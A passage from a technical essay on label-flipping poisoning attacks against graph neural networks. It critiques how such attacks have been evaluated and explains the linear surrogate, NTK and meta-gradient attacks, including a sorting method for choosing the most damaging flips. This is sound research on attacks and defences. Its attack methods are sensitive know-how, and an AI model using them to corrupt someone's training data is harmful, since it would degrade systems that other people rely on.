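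This noise is a serious problem for anyone who uses validation accuracy to decide which method is best. Researchers compare attacks by test accuracy, however, which in the corrected set-up for Cora-ML comes from 2,530 nodes instead of 1,000. The validation labels influence only the defender's choices, such as when to stop training. A defender with few labels will sometimes stop at the wrong moment, and the result should include this effect because it is a consequence of having few labels. Averaging over several splits then removes most of the noise.

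No real defender would choose the ratio of validation to training labels used on the small graphs, where 500 labels are reserved for validation. That number would be unremarkable with a larger training set. Gosch and colleagues, for example, train on 30 to 40 percent of the nodes in Cora-ML, or about 840 to 1,120 labels. The large citation graph ogbn-arxiv has 90,941 training nodes and 29,799 validation nodes, a ratio of about three to one.

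### Balanced and random choices of labelled nodes

The default evaluation also gives every class the same number of labels, usually 20 for training. But in all the datasets that Lingam and colleagues studied, two or three classes are much more common than the rest. A balanced split therefore labels a smaller share of the nodes in a common class than in a rare one.

An attacker can exploit this. If one class makes up 30 percent of Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes and another makes up 7 percent, a random split with 140 training labels gives the common class about 42 labels and the rare one about 10. The table shows what happens when an attacker with a 10 percent budget uses all 14 flips on one class.

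| | Common class, balanced split | Common class, random split | Rare class, balanced split | Rare class, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the class | 843 | 843 | 197 | 197 |
| Training labels | 20 | 42 | 20 | 10 |
| Nodes per training label | 42 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong labels after 14 flips | 70% | 33% | 70% | 100%, with four flips left over |

In the balanced split, 14 flips make most of the common class's labels wrong, and a model that learns from them may misclassify up to 30 percent of the graph. The same 14 flips in the random split leave two correct labels for every wrong one, and the attacker would need 22 flips to make most of that class's labels wrong.

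LafAK and the label propagation attack, as adapted to these graphs, both swap labels between the two most common classes. Because the flips are spread over two classes, the shares of wrong labels are lower than in the table, but these are the classes that a balanced split leaves short of labels. Fourteen random flips change about 10 percent of the labels in every class, however many labels the class has, so the choice of split should matter much less for random flips.

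Lingam and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora-ML with balanced and random splits. The learned attacks were considerably weaker on random splits, with accuracy changing by up to 17 points, while random and degree-based flips were less sensitive to the type of split. They argue that the extra labels from common classes in random splits help the model learn a more robust boundary between classes.

Most of the 17-point change in accuracy probably came from the attack becoming less effective. A random split also lets the model learn which topics are common, which might raise its accuracy even on clean labels. But any such gain should also have appeared under random flips, where accuracy changed less.

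The choice of split also affects the cap on attacks that swap labels between only two classes. Lingam and colleagues report that the cap disappears under their corrected set-up, so at large budgets it limits the attack under one kind of split but not the other.

Whether a balanced split is unrealistic depends on how the nodes were labeled. Choosing 20 nodes from each class requires knowing their classes in advance. A defender who instead labels nodes at random will need about 286 labels to get 20 from a class with 7 percent of the nodes. By then, a class with 30 percent will have about 86 labels, and the defender would have to discard 66 of them to balance the classes. This is as wasteful as training on only 140 of 640 labels.

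Balanced labels are plausible when people supply examples one class at a time. For example, a librarian might ask specialists for 20 typical papers on each topic. A defender may also add labels for rare classes because a random split can miss a class. If a class makes up 1 percent of the nodes, a random sample of 140 nodes has about a 24 percent chance of including none of its members. Many real projects probably label more nodes from common classes but set a minimum for rare ones.

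Random splits are also an idealisation, because labels often accumulate in some order, with older or better-known items labelled first. The standard split of ogbn-arxiv divides papers by publication date, and Lingam and colleagues kept it when they tested their attacks on that graph.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a rare class. In the table, the random split protects the common class but leaves the rare one with no correct labels. This barely affects overall accuracy, because the rare class contains only 7 percent of the nodes. For a defender who cares mainly about a rare class, such as fraudulent accounts in a social network, random splits combined with overall accuracy would make a successful attack look harmless. Reporting accuracy for each class would solve this without going back to balanced splits.

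On balance, the random split is the better default because it needs no knowledge of the classes and wastes no labels. Researchers have only partly adopted it. Bissessur and colleagues used the 2024 splits for the three citation graphs, but for two co-authorship networks they followed an older convention of 20 training labels and 30 validation labels per class. Those splits are balanced, and their validation sets are 50 percent larger than their training sets. With a 10 percent budget, one of the 2024 attacks lowered a GCN's accuracy by 25.8 points on the physics co-authorship network and by 18.0 points on Cora-ML. This difference does not show that the physics network is more fragile, because the defender's labels came from a different kind of split.

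### Clean validation labels

Earlier studies let the attacker change training labels but never validation labels. This restriction is hard to justify, because the labels usually come from the same crowd workers or automated process and the defender splits them into training and validation sets only afterwards.

Lingam and colleagues also argued that a defender who had validation labels known to be clean could train on those and ignore the suspect labels, so the attack would achieve nothing. To demonstrate this, they trained a GCN on clean validation labels alone for 200 rounds, on ten different splits. It reached 85.30 percent accuracy on Cora-ML, 75.62 percent on Citeseer and 82.40 percent on Pubmed.

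How convincing this is depends on how many clean labels the model had, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text describes a small set with 20 labels per class, but the caption above the results calls the validation set "large", which would fit the 500 labels of the default evaluation. The text is probably right, because it also gives the labels as about 5 percent of Cora-ML, 6 percent of Citeseer and 0.3 percent of Pubmed. Those shares match 20 labels per class (140, 120 and 60 labels), whereas 500 labels would be 18, 24 and 2.5 percent.

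The accuracies are a little high for so few labels. With the same numbers of clean training labels, Bissessur and colleagues measured 82.7, 74.1 and 79.4 percent for a GCN on the three graphs. But their model was smaller, with 16 hidden units instead of 64, and differences of two or three points between implementations are common. Accuracy is also not a reliable guide to the number of labels. Gosch and colleagues report 78.77 percent for a GCN trained on Cora-ML with several times as many labels.

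If the smaller count is correct, the argument undermines the default evaluation. In that set-up, LafAK with a 5 percent budget lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 66.4 percent, while the defender had 500 clean validation labels. The defender could have expected an accuracy of around 85 percent by training on 140 of those labels and discarding the poisoned training set. Much of the damage therefore came from the defender's choice of training set.

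The argument doesn't extend to every clean validation set, because a very small one can't replace the training set. Gosch and colleagues split the labels of Cora-ML among 80 GCNs, so that each model had only about ten, and let the models vote. Even with clean labels, the vote was right for only about 40 percent of the test nodes, and a single model would probably do no better. A defender with ten trusted labels should therefore still use the other 140, even if some of those are wrong. Having only a few trusted labels is realistic, since crowdsourcing projects often include a few questions with known answers to check on their workers, and a defender can always verify a handful of labels by hand.

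A defender can also use both sets, by training a model on the trusted labels and keeping only the suspect labels that match its predictions. Suppose there are 140 trusted labels and 140 suspect ones, 14 of which are wrong. A model with 85 percent accuracy would match about 107 of the 126 correct suspect labels. It would match a wrong label only by making the same mistake that the attacker planted. If it errs on those nodes as often as on others, this happens for at most two of the 14. The defender would gain about 109 extra labels, of which at most two are wrong.

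The gain would be smaller in practice than the count implies. The filter keeps labels for nodes that the model already classifies correctly, and training on these improves the model least. An attacker who expected such a filter would also flip the labels of nodes that are hard to classify. Still, training on the trusted labels alone gives a lower bound on what the defender can achieve, and there may well be better ways to use those labels.

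*A Cognac shot to forget bad memories* (2024) gives some support to this. It introduced a method for removing the effects of manipulated data from trained GNNs when the developer has identified only part of that data. With 5 percent of it identified, the method recovered most of the performance of a model trained on fully corrected data, and did better than retraining without the identified items. The result doesn't transfer directly, because the method relies on items known to be bad rather than labels known to be good. But it shows that a little reliable information can be more useful when combined with suspect data than when used only to decide what to delete.

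Gosch and colleagues describe another way to combine clean and suspect data. Their general scheme divides the suspect data into groups, trains one model on each group together with all the data known to be clean, and takes a majority vote, so a wrong label can affect only one model. In their label-flipping experiments, all the labels were suspect and only the edges and features were clean, but the scheme could use trusted labels without any change.

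Lingam and colleagues were therefore right that it makes no sense to test an attack with a clean validation set as large as the training set. It is reasonable to assume that the defender has a small set of trusted labels, but a fair test must then let the defender make good use of them. The earlier attack papers used the clean labels only for validation.

The 2024 correction by Lingam and colleagues makes the stricter assumption that any label may be poisoned. On Cora-ML, the attacker poisons a pool of 280 labels without knowing how the defender will then split it into training and validation sets. Lingam and colleagues average the results over ten splits. With a 5 percent budget, the attacker changes 14 labels. On average, seven of these end up in the training set, though the number will usually be between four and ten.

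Unlike poisoned training labels, poisoned validation labels harm the model indirectly, by misleading the defender about which weights to keep. Suppose the attacker has given most of the labelled papers in one part of the graph the same false topic, in both the training and validation sets. A model that assigns these papers to their true topic gets a worse validation score than one that has learned the false topic, so the defender stops training too late and chooses the wrong settings. When the validation labels are clean, the score falls as the model begins to fit the attacker's labels, and the defender can stop in time.

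Lingam and colleagues isolated this effect by comparing a small clean validation set with one drawn from the poisoned pool. On Cora-ML with a GCN, poisoning the validation labels made every attack they tested stronger. Evaluations with clean validation labels had understated the damage these attacks can do, while balanced splits had exaggerated it. The net effect depends on the graph. On Citeseer and Pubmed, LafAK did more damage at some budgets under the corrected splits than under the default ones.

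## Untuned models and the combined effect of the faults

Even with a realistic set of labels, a defender who trains the model badly will make an attack look strong. The earlier papers on GNNs trained their target models with default hyperparameters that other researchers had chosen on clean data. These settings fit the training set closely, which helps when every label is correct, but when a few of the 140 labels are wrong, the model learns those too. Lingam and colleagues found that a short search for better settings weakened the attacks considerably.

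### How the settings change what a GCN learns

Kipf and Welling's settings for citation graphs, which became the usual defaults, were a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay of 0.0005 and dropout of 0.5.

*Weight decay* penalises large weights. Its effect is easiest to see in ridge regression, the model that LafAK solves in place of the GCN, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One can split the features of the training nodes into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. Of whatever the labels contribute along a pattern, ridge regression keeps the share

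$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a pattern that many papers share ($s = 10$) keeps 91 percent of its contribution, and a pattern peculiar to one paper ($s = 0.1$) keeps 9 percent. A single wrong label among similar nodes with correct labels contributes mostly to weak patterns, so a stronger penalty removes most of its effect and little correct information. Several wrong labels on similar nodes contribute to a strong pattern, and no penalty can remove their effect without also removing correct information.

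*Dropout* sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to reproduce one paper's wrong label from a few rare words. *Early stopping* ends training when the validation loss stops falling. Neural networks usually learn what many examples have in common before they memorise the exceptions, so stopping early can keep the model from memorising some of the wrong labels.

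The *learning rate* sets the size of each training step. Lingam and colleagues observed that models recover better from poisoning at higher learning rates, but they give no figures or explanation. Large steps may keep the weights from settling into the narrow fit needed to match an isolated wrong label. They could also make a model memorise wrong labels sooner, and the benefit would then depend on stopping training at the right time.

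### A search with 20 trials

For each model, Lingam and colleagues searched learning rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1, weight decay of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005, and dropout of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They ran 20 trials over the 48 possible combinations, using Optuna, which chooses what to try next from earlier results. Every model trained for at most 1,000 rounds, stopping after 100 without improvement. None of the learning rates was below the usual default, so the search couldn't show whether lower rates would also have helped.

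On Cora-ML, tuning raised a GCN's accuracy most at large budgets and under the learned attacks. The second result makes sense because a learned attack chooses its flips for a model with particular settings, while random flips don't depend on those settings. For example, LafAK's matrix $M$ contains a fixed penalty $\lambda$, so a defender who trains with a different penalty has a slightly different model from the one the attacker solved for.

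After tuning, the maximum gradient attack did no better than random flips at budgets of 5 and 15 percent. At 5 percent, it had little advantage even under the default evaluation, where a GCN's accuracy was 78.7 percent after the attack and 80.0 percent after random flips. That difference is well within the attack's spread of 2.5 points across splits. At 15 percent, the attack lost a much larger advantage, since the default accuracies were 63.7 and 76.2 percent. Tuning may not explain all of that loss, because the default figures also come from balanced splits.

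A defender can tune a model on Cora-ML in about three and a half minutes, running 20 trials at 10.2 seconds each. A researcher who repeats the search for ten splits and five budgets needs 1,000 training runs, or nearly three hours, for each pair of attack and model. This may be why earlier studies skipped tuning, but it doesn't justify assuming that a defender would skip it too.

### Tuning as a control

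Research outside graphs had already found the same distortion. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, attacked logistic regression on three two-class image tasks. When they chose the regularization penalty on clean data and held it fixed, the attacks raised the error sharply. A very large fixed penalty kept the error stable but made the model inaccurate even without an attack. When they chose the penalty again for each poisoned dataset, the error rose much less, and accuracy on clean data was as good as before. The best penalty grew with the number of poisoned examples.

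Their attacker added new examples with manipulated features instead of flipping labels, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to GNNs. But the experiment shows that tuning once, on clean data, is not enough. For a fair measurement of $\Delta(H, D)$, the defender $D$ has to include the tuning, with the same number of trials for clean labels as for every poisoned set. Bissessur and colleagues ran 50 trials per method, more than twice as many as Lingam and colleagues, but kept the chosen settings fixed across all experiments, so their defender is tuned but doesn't respond to the attack.

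Default settings can also change which method looks best. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for learning from crowd workers' labels on a set of newswire articles. The method that ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, and the one that ranked ninth rose to first. Comparisons between attacks probably have the same problem, since an attack that wins against an untuned model may do so because of that model's settings.

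One could object that a tuned defender also calls for a better attacker. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\Lambda}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\;\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}, w^{*}),$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the hyperparameters, $\mathcal{D}_p$ the poisoned examples, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}}$ the validation data and $w^{*}$ the trained weights. Their attack takes into account that the defender will choose new settings in response. LafAK and the maximum gradient attack make no such allowance. Their weakness against tuned models is therefore a fact about those attacks, and a version that anticipated the search might recover some of the lost ground.

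### Choosing settings with poisoned validation labels

Tuning compares models on validation labels, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assumed the defender could trust. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) makes the same assumption and recommends using trusted examples for validation. The faithful evaluation gives the defender no trusted labels, so tuning may select the wrong settings.

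Random errors in the validation labels do little harm. Suppose each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of changing to a random wrong class, out of $C$ classes in total. A model with true accuracy $a$ then matches, on average, the share

$$(1-\epsilon)\,a + \frac{\epsilon}{C-1}(1-a)$$

of the validation labels. With seven classes and 10 percent of the labels wrong, a model with 80 percent accuracy scores 72.3 percent, and one with 75 percent accuracy scores 67.9 percent. Both scores are too low, but the better model still wins. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a more general result of this kind and concludes that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for tuning and early stopping. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) supports this with experiments on standard image datasets, including noise that affects some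 classes more than others.

The formula assumes that a model's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A successful attack breaks this assumption because the same false pattern appears in the training and validation labels. Suppose 14 of 140 validation labels are wrong. Model A is largely unaffected by the attack and classifies 112 nodes correctly, including 11 of the 14 with wrong labels. It matches 101 of the correct labels and at most three of the wrong ones, so it scores at most 74 percent. Model B has learned the attacker's pattern. It classifies only 105 nodes correctly but reproduces all 14 wrong labels, so it scores 85 percent. The defender therefore keeps model B, although its true accuracy is five points lower than model A's.

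Few attacks would mislead a model so completely, but a similar reversal has occurred with label noise that depended on the image. In an experiment in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), 40 percent of the training and validation labels were wrong. One classifier scored 45.9 percent on the noisy validation labels and 69.9 percent on clean ones. Another scored higher on the noisy labels but lower on the clean ones.

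Herde and colleagues developed ways to tune with unreliable labels and found them effective across 35 datasets. Their methods use a record of which worker gave each label, and often several labels for the same item. The citation graphs in the attack papers have one label per node and no such record, so a defender can't easily tell which validation labels should get less weight.

Two sets of results from Lingam and colleagues suggest that poisoned validation labels can cancel the benefit of tuning. Both are for one of the paper's own attacks, which swaps labels between two classes, against a GCN on Cora-ML.

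| Budget | Accuracy without tuning | Accuracy with tuning, faithful evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| 15% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 60.1% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

At budgets of 15 and 20 percent, the tuned model did about five points worse than the untuned one, a gap larger than the spread across splits. The paper doesn't specify whether the untuned models also had poisoned validation labels. If they did, tuning did harm, and if their validation labels were clean, tuning failed to make up for the loss of reliable validation. Either way, tuning protects much less when the attacker can change any label.

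### Correcting the faults one after another

To measure the combined effect of the faults, Lingam and colleagues corrected the set-up for LafAK on Cora-ML in four steps, keeping each correction as they added the next. They first reduced the validation set to the size of the training set, then replaced balanced splits with random ones, tuned the model, and finally poisoned the validation labels. The other two faults, unreported spread and untested defences, concern reporting and the choice of models, so they did not need separate steps.

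The experiment covered four models: GCN, GAT, APPNP and CPGCN. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions through the graph. CPGCN is the community-based defence that Zhang and colleagues published with LafAK.

On average, switching to random splits had the largest effect, followed by tuning. Accuracy under LafAK rose by about nine points across the models from the first set-up to the last. The first three corrections together must have raised it by more than that, because poisoning the validation labels made the attack stronger again.

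The order in which the faults are corrected doesn't change their combined effect, but it does change how much of that effect is attributed to each fault. In an invented example, a model has 60 percent accuracy under attack, 70 percent with tuning alone, 72 percent with random splits alone, and 75 percent with both. If tuning comes first, it accounts for 10 points and random splits for 5. If random splits come first, they account for 12 points and tuning for 3. Such overlap is likely here, because both corrections reduce the influence of the same wrong labels.

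Tuning was also added before the validation labels were poisoned, so the search still used clean labels. If the order had been reversed, tuning would probably have received less credit. The four corrections can be applied in 24 orders and form 16 combinations, and the experiment measured five of those combinations. Averaging over all the orders would divide the effect more fairly, but it would require results for all 16 combinations. The finding that splits matter more than tuning is therefore less secure than the total effect.

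### LafAK under both evaluations

Readers can check the total for the GCN using the paper's tables, which give accuracy on Cora-ML under LafAK, with the standard deviation across splits in brackets. The last column comes from a 2026 experiment by Bissessur and colleagues that used the same splits and corrected protocol.

| Budget | Default evaluation | Faithful evaluation | Difference in points | Re-run by Bissessur and colleagues |
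|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.43 (2.29) | 76.38 (2.10) | 9.95 | 80.06 |
| 10% | 67.33 (3.68) | 73.98 (1.03) | 6.65 | 73.68 |
| 15% | 58.93 (2.38) | 67.50 (2.78) | 8.57 | not tested |
| 20% | 55.94 (3.44) | 63.49 (1.26) | 7.55 | 61.45 |

The differences average 8.2 points, close to the average of about nine over four models and a slightly different set of budgets. Under the default evaluation, the GCN was slightly more accurate at a budget of 10 percent than at 5 percent. This is probably noise, since the change is much smaller than the spread, but it helps explain why the two evaluations differ most at 5 percent and least at 10.

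The re-run used a smaller GCN and still came within about two points of the original at the 10 and 20 percent budgets, though it was 3.7 points higher at 5 percent. A GAT in the same experiment fell from 82.8 percent with clean labels to 79.1, 75.8 and 62.9 percent at the 5, 10 and 20 percent budgets, close to the GCN's results.

These are differences in accuracy, and they equal differences in damage only if the model's clean accuracy is the same under both evaluations. Writing $c$ for clean accuracy and $p$ for accuracy under attack, the default evaluation overstates the damage by

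$$(c_{\text{default}} - p_{\text{default}}) - (c_{\text{faithful}} - p_{\text{faithful}}) = (p_{\text{faithful}} - p_{\text{default}}) + (c_{\text{default}} - c_{\text{faithful}}).$$

The tables give the first bracket on the right but not the second, though other results in the paper narrow down the missing values. Random flips with a 5 percent budget left a GCN at 80.0 percent accuracy under the default evaluation, and the label propagation attack left it at 80.5 percent under the faithful one. Wrong labels seldom improve a model's accuracy, so clean accuracy was probably above 80 percent under both evaluations.

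A rough estimate can use the 85.3 percent accuracy that a GCN reached when trained on 20 clean labels per class and the 82.7 percent that Bissessur and colleagues measured on the corrected splits. With a 5 percent budget, LafAK would then reduce accuracy by 18.9 points under the default evaluation and by 6.3 under the faithful one. The default evaluation would overstate the damage by an average of 10.8 points across the four budgets, instead of 8.2.

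But those two clean accuracies come from different implementations, and the true difference could have the opposite sign. Random splits and tuning may both raise clean accuracy. If clean accuracy were three points higher under the faithful evaluation, the average overstatement would be 5.2 points. LafAK's strength on Cora-ML was overstated in any of these cases, but the size of the overstatement is uncertain by several points.

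In the faithful evaluation, LafAK still left a GCN at 63.5 percent accuracy with a 20 percent budget and at 52.8 percent with a 30 percent budget. A conference poster by Lingam and colleagues describes the existing attacks as ineffective once the faults are corrected, which is too strong a claim for LafAK.

### Where Citeseer and Pubmed differ

Cora-ML fits the pattern better than Citeseer and Pubmed, where the corrected set-up made LafAK stronger at some budgets. The number of classes probably explains the Pubmed result. Random splits weaken LafAK by giving its two target classes more labels. On Cora-ML, those classes have only 40 of the 140 training labels in a balanced split, so a random split can add many more. On Pubmed, two of the three classes already have 40 of the 60 labels, so a random split can add at most 20. The defender on Pubmed also loses more from the other corrections, which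 replace 500 clean validation labels with 60 that may be poisoned. This explanation is less convincing for Citeseer, which has six classes and keeps 120 validation labels.

The results of Bissessur and colleagues are consistent with this. Under the corrected protocol, LafAK with a 5 percent budget lowered a GCN's accuracy by 2.6 points on Cora-ML, 6.2 on Citeseer and 7.3 on Pubmed. On Pubmed, this budget is an average of three wrong training labels. The nine-point overstatement is therefore specific to Cora-ML, and subtracting it from older results on other graphs would not correct them.

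## Stronger attacks from linear surrogates and from meta-gradients

LafAK approximates both halves of the two-level problem by replacing the GCN with ridge regression and the exact choice of flips with a gradient search, yet it still does considerable damage under the faithful evaluation. In 2024, Lingam and colleagues proposed two kinds of attack that each remove one of these approximations. The linear surrogate attack keeps the ridge regression and finds the best flips for it exactly. The meta attack works on the GCN itself and follows the effect of each label through training. Under the faithful evaluation, the meta attack was weaker than the linear surrogate attack, even though it targets the kind of model that the defender trains.

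### Predictions that are linear in the labels

Like LafAK, the linear surrogate attack deletes the ReLU and runs ridge regression on the diffused features $\hat{X} = \hat{A}^2X$. Instead of labels of $+1$ and $-1$, it fits the label matrix $H$, with one column for each class:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\lVert \hat{X}_l\theta - H\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{Y}_u = \hat{X}_u\theta^{*} = MH.$$

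$M$ has the same formula as LafAK's matrix. Its entry $M_{il}$ measures how much the label of training node $l$ contributes to the scores of test node $i$. Extra classes add columns to $H$ but leave $M$ unchanged, so the attack can handle any number of classes.

Lingam and colleagues searched for the penalty $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 1,000. According to the paper's main text, they chose the value with the highest validation accuracy, averaged over splits. But according to an appendix, they chose the attack's settings to minimise test accuracy. Tuning the attack on test accuracy, which the experiments also report, could make it look a little stronger than it is.

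For the outer problem, the attack minimises the sum of the test nodes' scores for their true classes. This sum is linear in $H$, unlike the number of errors. Lingam and colleagues also considered using each test node's highest-scoring class, but that requires extra binary variables and scales less well.

The total splits into one term for each training node. Let $y_i$ be the true class of test node $i$ and $h_l$ the class that the attacker gives to training node $l$. Then

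$$\sum_{i} (MH)_{i,y_i} = \sum_{l} w_{l,h_l}, \qquad w_{lc} = \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} M_{il}.$$

The number $w_{lc}$ is node $l$'s total influence on the test nodes of class $c$. Flipping the node's label from $p$ to $q$ does damage equal to $w_{lp} - w_{lq}$, because the flip removes the support that the correct label gave to test nodes in $p$ but adds some support to test nodes in $q$.

None of this depends on the other labels. For each node, the attacker finds the wrong class with the smallest $w_{lc}$ and records the damage. The best possible attack on the surrogate's total score is then to flip the labels with the largest positive damage, up to the budget.

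As an example, take four labelled nodes, three classes and five test nodes, with this matrix $M$:

| Test node | True class | Node 1 (A) | Node 2 (A) | Node 3 (B) | Node 4 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| $t_2$ | A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $t_3$ | B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $t_4$ | B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| $t_5$ | C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Adding up each column within each true class gives the influences:

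| Labelled node | Influence on A | Influence on B | Influence on C | Best new class | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | C | 1.2 |
| 2 (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | C | 0.4 |
| 3 (B) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | C | 1.0 |
| 4 (C) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A | 0.7 |

With clean labels, the total is 3.6 and the surrogate classifies all five test nodes correctly. With a budget of one, the attacker relabels node 1 as class C. The total falls to 2.4, and the surrogate misclassifies $t_1$ and $t_2$. With a budget of two, the attacker also relabels node 3 as class C. The total falls to 1.4, and the surrogate classifies only $t_5$ correctly.

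The total is only a rough guide to the number of errors. Flipping node 2 alone would lower it by 0.4 without causing any error, because every test node's true class would keep its lead. The attack also assumes that flips never reinforce each other. The greedy solver and the maximum gradient attack handled interactions between flips badly, and the linear surrogate attack avoids the problem by using an objective that has none. It solves that objective exactly, but the flips it finds may not be the ones that lower accuracy most.

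### Two propositions and a gap in a proof

Lingam and colleagues found the exact solution with a linear program. They relaxed the problem so that the entries of $H$ can take any value between 0 and 1, which lets standard solvers handle it efficiently. According to their first proposition, the optimal solution to this relaxed problem still consists of whole numbers, so the attacker can use it without rounding.

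The second proposition covers an attacker who fixes each node's new class in advance. The attacker computes $w_{lq} - w_{lp}$ for each node, which in the notation above is the damage with its sign reversed. The best attack flips the labels of the $\lfloor\epsilon L\rfloor$ nodes with the most negative values, where $L$ is the number of labels.

The published proof of the first proposition has a gap. It relies on total unimodularity, a property of matrices whose square submatrices all have determinant $-1$, 0 or 1. When the full constraint matrix of a linear program has this property and the bounds are whole numbers, every corner of the feasible region has whole-number coordinates. The proof treats the constraints in two separate blocks, one that gives each node a single label and one that enforces the budget. But two matrices can each have the property and lose it when stacked, as the rows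 $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ do. The budget block also lacks the property on its own, because it contains

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant 2.

The proposition is still true, and the per-node argument proves it. In the relaxed program, the attacker can move a fraction $m_l$ of node $l$'s label to other classes, which uses up $m_l$ of the budget. The most damage this can do is $m_l d_l$, where $d_l$ is the damage from moving the whole label to the best wrong class. With a budget of $k$ labels, the attacker therefore maximises

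$$\sum_l m_l d_l \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le m_l \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_l m_l \le k.$$

If $k$ is a whole number, it is optimal to completely flip the labels of the $k$ nodes with the largest positive $d_l$, because moving any of the budget to another node would replace one $d_l$ with another that is no larger. When several nodes tie, partly flipping their labels can be equally good. All the budgets tested on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed are whole numbers of labels.

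This argument also extends beyond the two propositions to attackers who choose the new classes freely. A sort is enough there too, so the attack never needs a linear program. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses a similar sort for a single test point. It ranks the labels by how much each could reduce the lead of one class over another, and proves that flipping them in that order closes the gap with the fewest flips. That result is exact for a prediction because it concerns only one lead. The linear surrogate attack instead sums scores over thousands of test nodes, and the sum doesn't determine how many of those scores cross a threshold.

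### The neural tangent kernel version

The second surrogate keeps the ReLU. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes what a network learns when it is extremely wide and trains in very small steps. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_{W}\left\langle \frac{\partial F(W,x)}{\partial W},\, \frac{\partial F(W,x')}{\partial W}\right\rangle,$$

where $F$ is the network's output and the average runs over random starting weights $W$. A large value means that a change in the weights that raises the output at $x$ also tends to raise it at $x'$. This suits label poisoning well, since a false label can affect other nodes only through the shared weights.

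Sabanayagam, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2022), in *Analysis of Convolutions, Non-linearity and Depth in Graph Neural Networks*, derived the kernel for GCNs of any depth. With two layers, it is

$$\Theta = \hat{A}E\hat{A}^{\top} + \hat{A}(\Sigma\odot\dot{E})\hat{A}^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \hat{A}XX^{\top}\hat{A}^{\top}.$$

Up to a constant, each entry of $E$ is the average product of the ReLU's outputs at a pair of nodes, and each entry of $\dot{E}$ is the average product of its slopes there. The first term comes from the second layer's weights and the second term from the first layer's. Without the ReLU, $E$ equals $\Sigma$ and every entry of $\dot{E}$ is 1, so the kernel reduces to $2\hat{X}\hat{X}^{\top}$, twice the matrix of inner products between the diffused features. The SGC surrogate therefore corresponds to the same infinitely wide GCN without the ReLU.

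The 2022 analysis also helps explain why removing the ReLU reduces accuracy only slightly. In a random graph model with built-in classes, the kernels of linear GCNs separated the classes as well as the kernels of ReLU GCNs, or slightly better. But similar accuracy doesn't imply similar robustness. On the Karate Club network, the linear model was much more robust than the ReLU model.

Lingam and colleagues replace $\hat{X}$ with the kernel matrix, so a node's features are its kernel values with all the nodes in the graph. Their formulation differs slightly from standard kernel regression because the penalty applies to the coefficients of these new features. The surrogate is therefore related but not identical to an infinitely wide GCN. Its predictions are still linear in the labels, and the same sorting step solves the attack.

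The two surrogates differ greatly in cost on a large graph. For the 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv, the full kernel matrix has about 29 billion entries, or roughly 115 gigabytes in single precision. The SGC version can avoid large matrices, because all the influences follow from

$$W = \hat{X}_l(\hat{X}_l^{\top}\hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}(\hat{X}_u^{\top}Y_u).$$

Here $W$ holds the numbers $w_{lc}$. The matrix to invert is only 128 by 128 because each node has 128 features. The linear program for the same attack would have about 4.8 million label variables and as many auxiliary variables.

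In later experiments, Bissessur and colleagues found that the existing implementations of both versions did not scale to ogbn-arxiv, so they attacked smaller subgraphs separately and merged the results. On a network of Amazon products, the optimisation for the NTK attack failed to converge at a budget of 30 percent. Computing and sorting the influences instead would remove the convergence problem and let the SGC version run on all of ogbn-arxiv.

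### The meta attack

The meta attack treats the labels as settings to optimise. A meta-gradient measures how a small change in a setting would alter the result of training. To compute it, the attacker trains a GCN for a fixed number of steps, records every step, and differentiates backwards through them all. With a learning rate $\eta$, the steps are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta_t; A, X, H), \qquad t = 0, \dots, 14,$$

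and the attacker adjusts $H$ to make $\theta_{15}$ do badly on the test nodes. Lingam and colleagues used 15 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the GCN and 0.1 for the labels.

A single step shows what the gradient measures. Its entry for training node $l$ and class $c$ would be

$$\eta\;\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\theta_1; A, X, Y_u)\cdot\nabla_{\theta}\ln Z_{lc}(\theta_0).$$

This is large when the change in weights that makes class $c$ more likely at node $l$ also raises the loss on the test nodes. The NTK consists of similar products between gradients, averaged over random starting weights. The meta attack computes these products for a GCN of ordinary width and accounts for how they change during training.

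Labels can't change gradually, so the attack learns scores and samples flips from them. Each round of the standard version has five steps:

1. For every training node, sample a new class from a learned set of probabilities.
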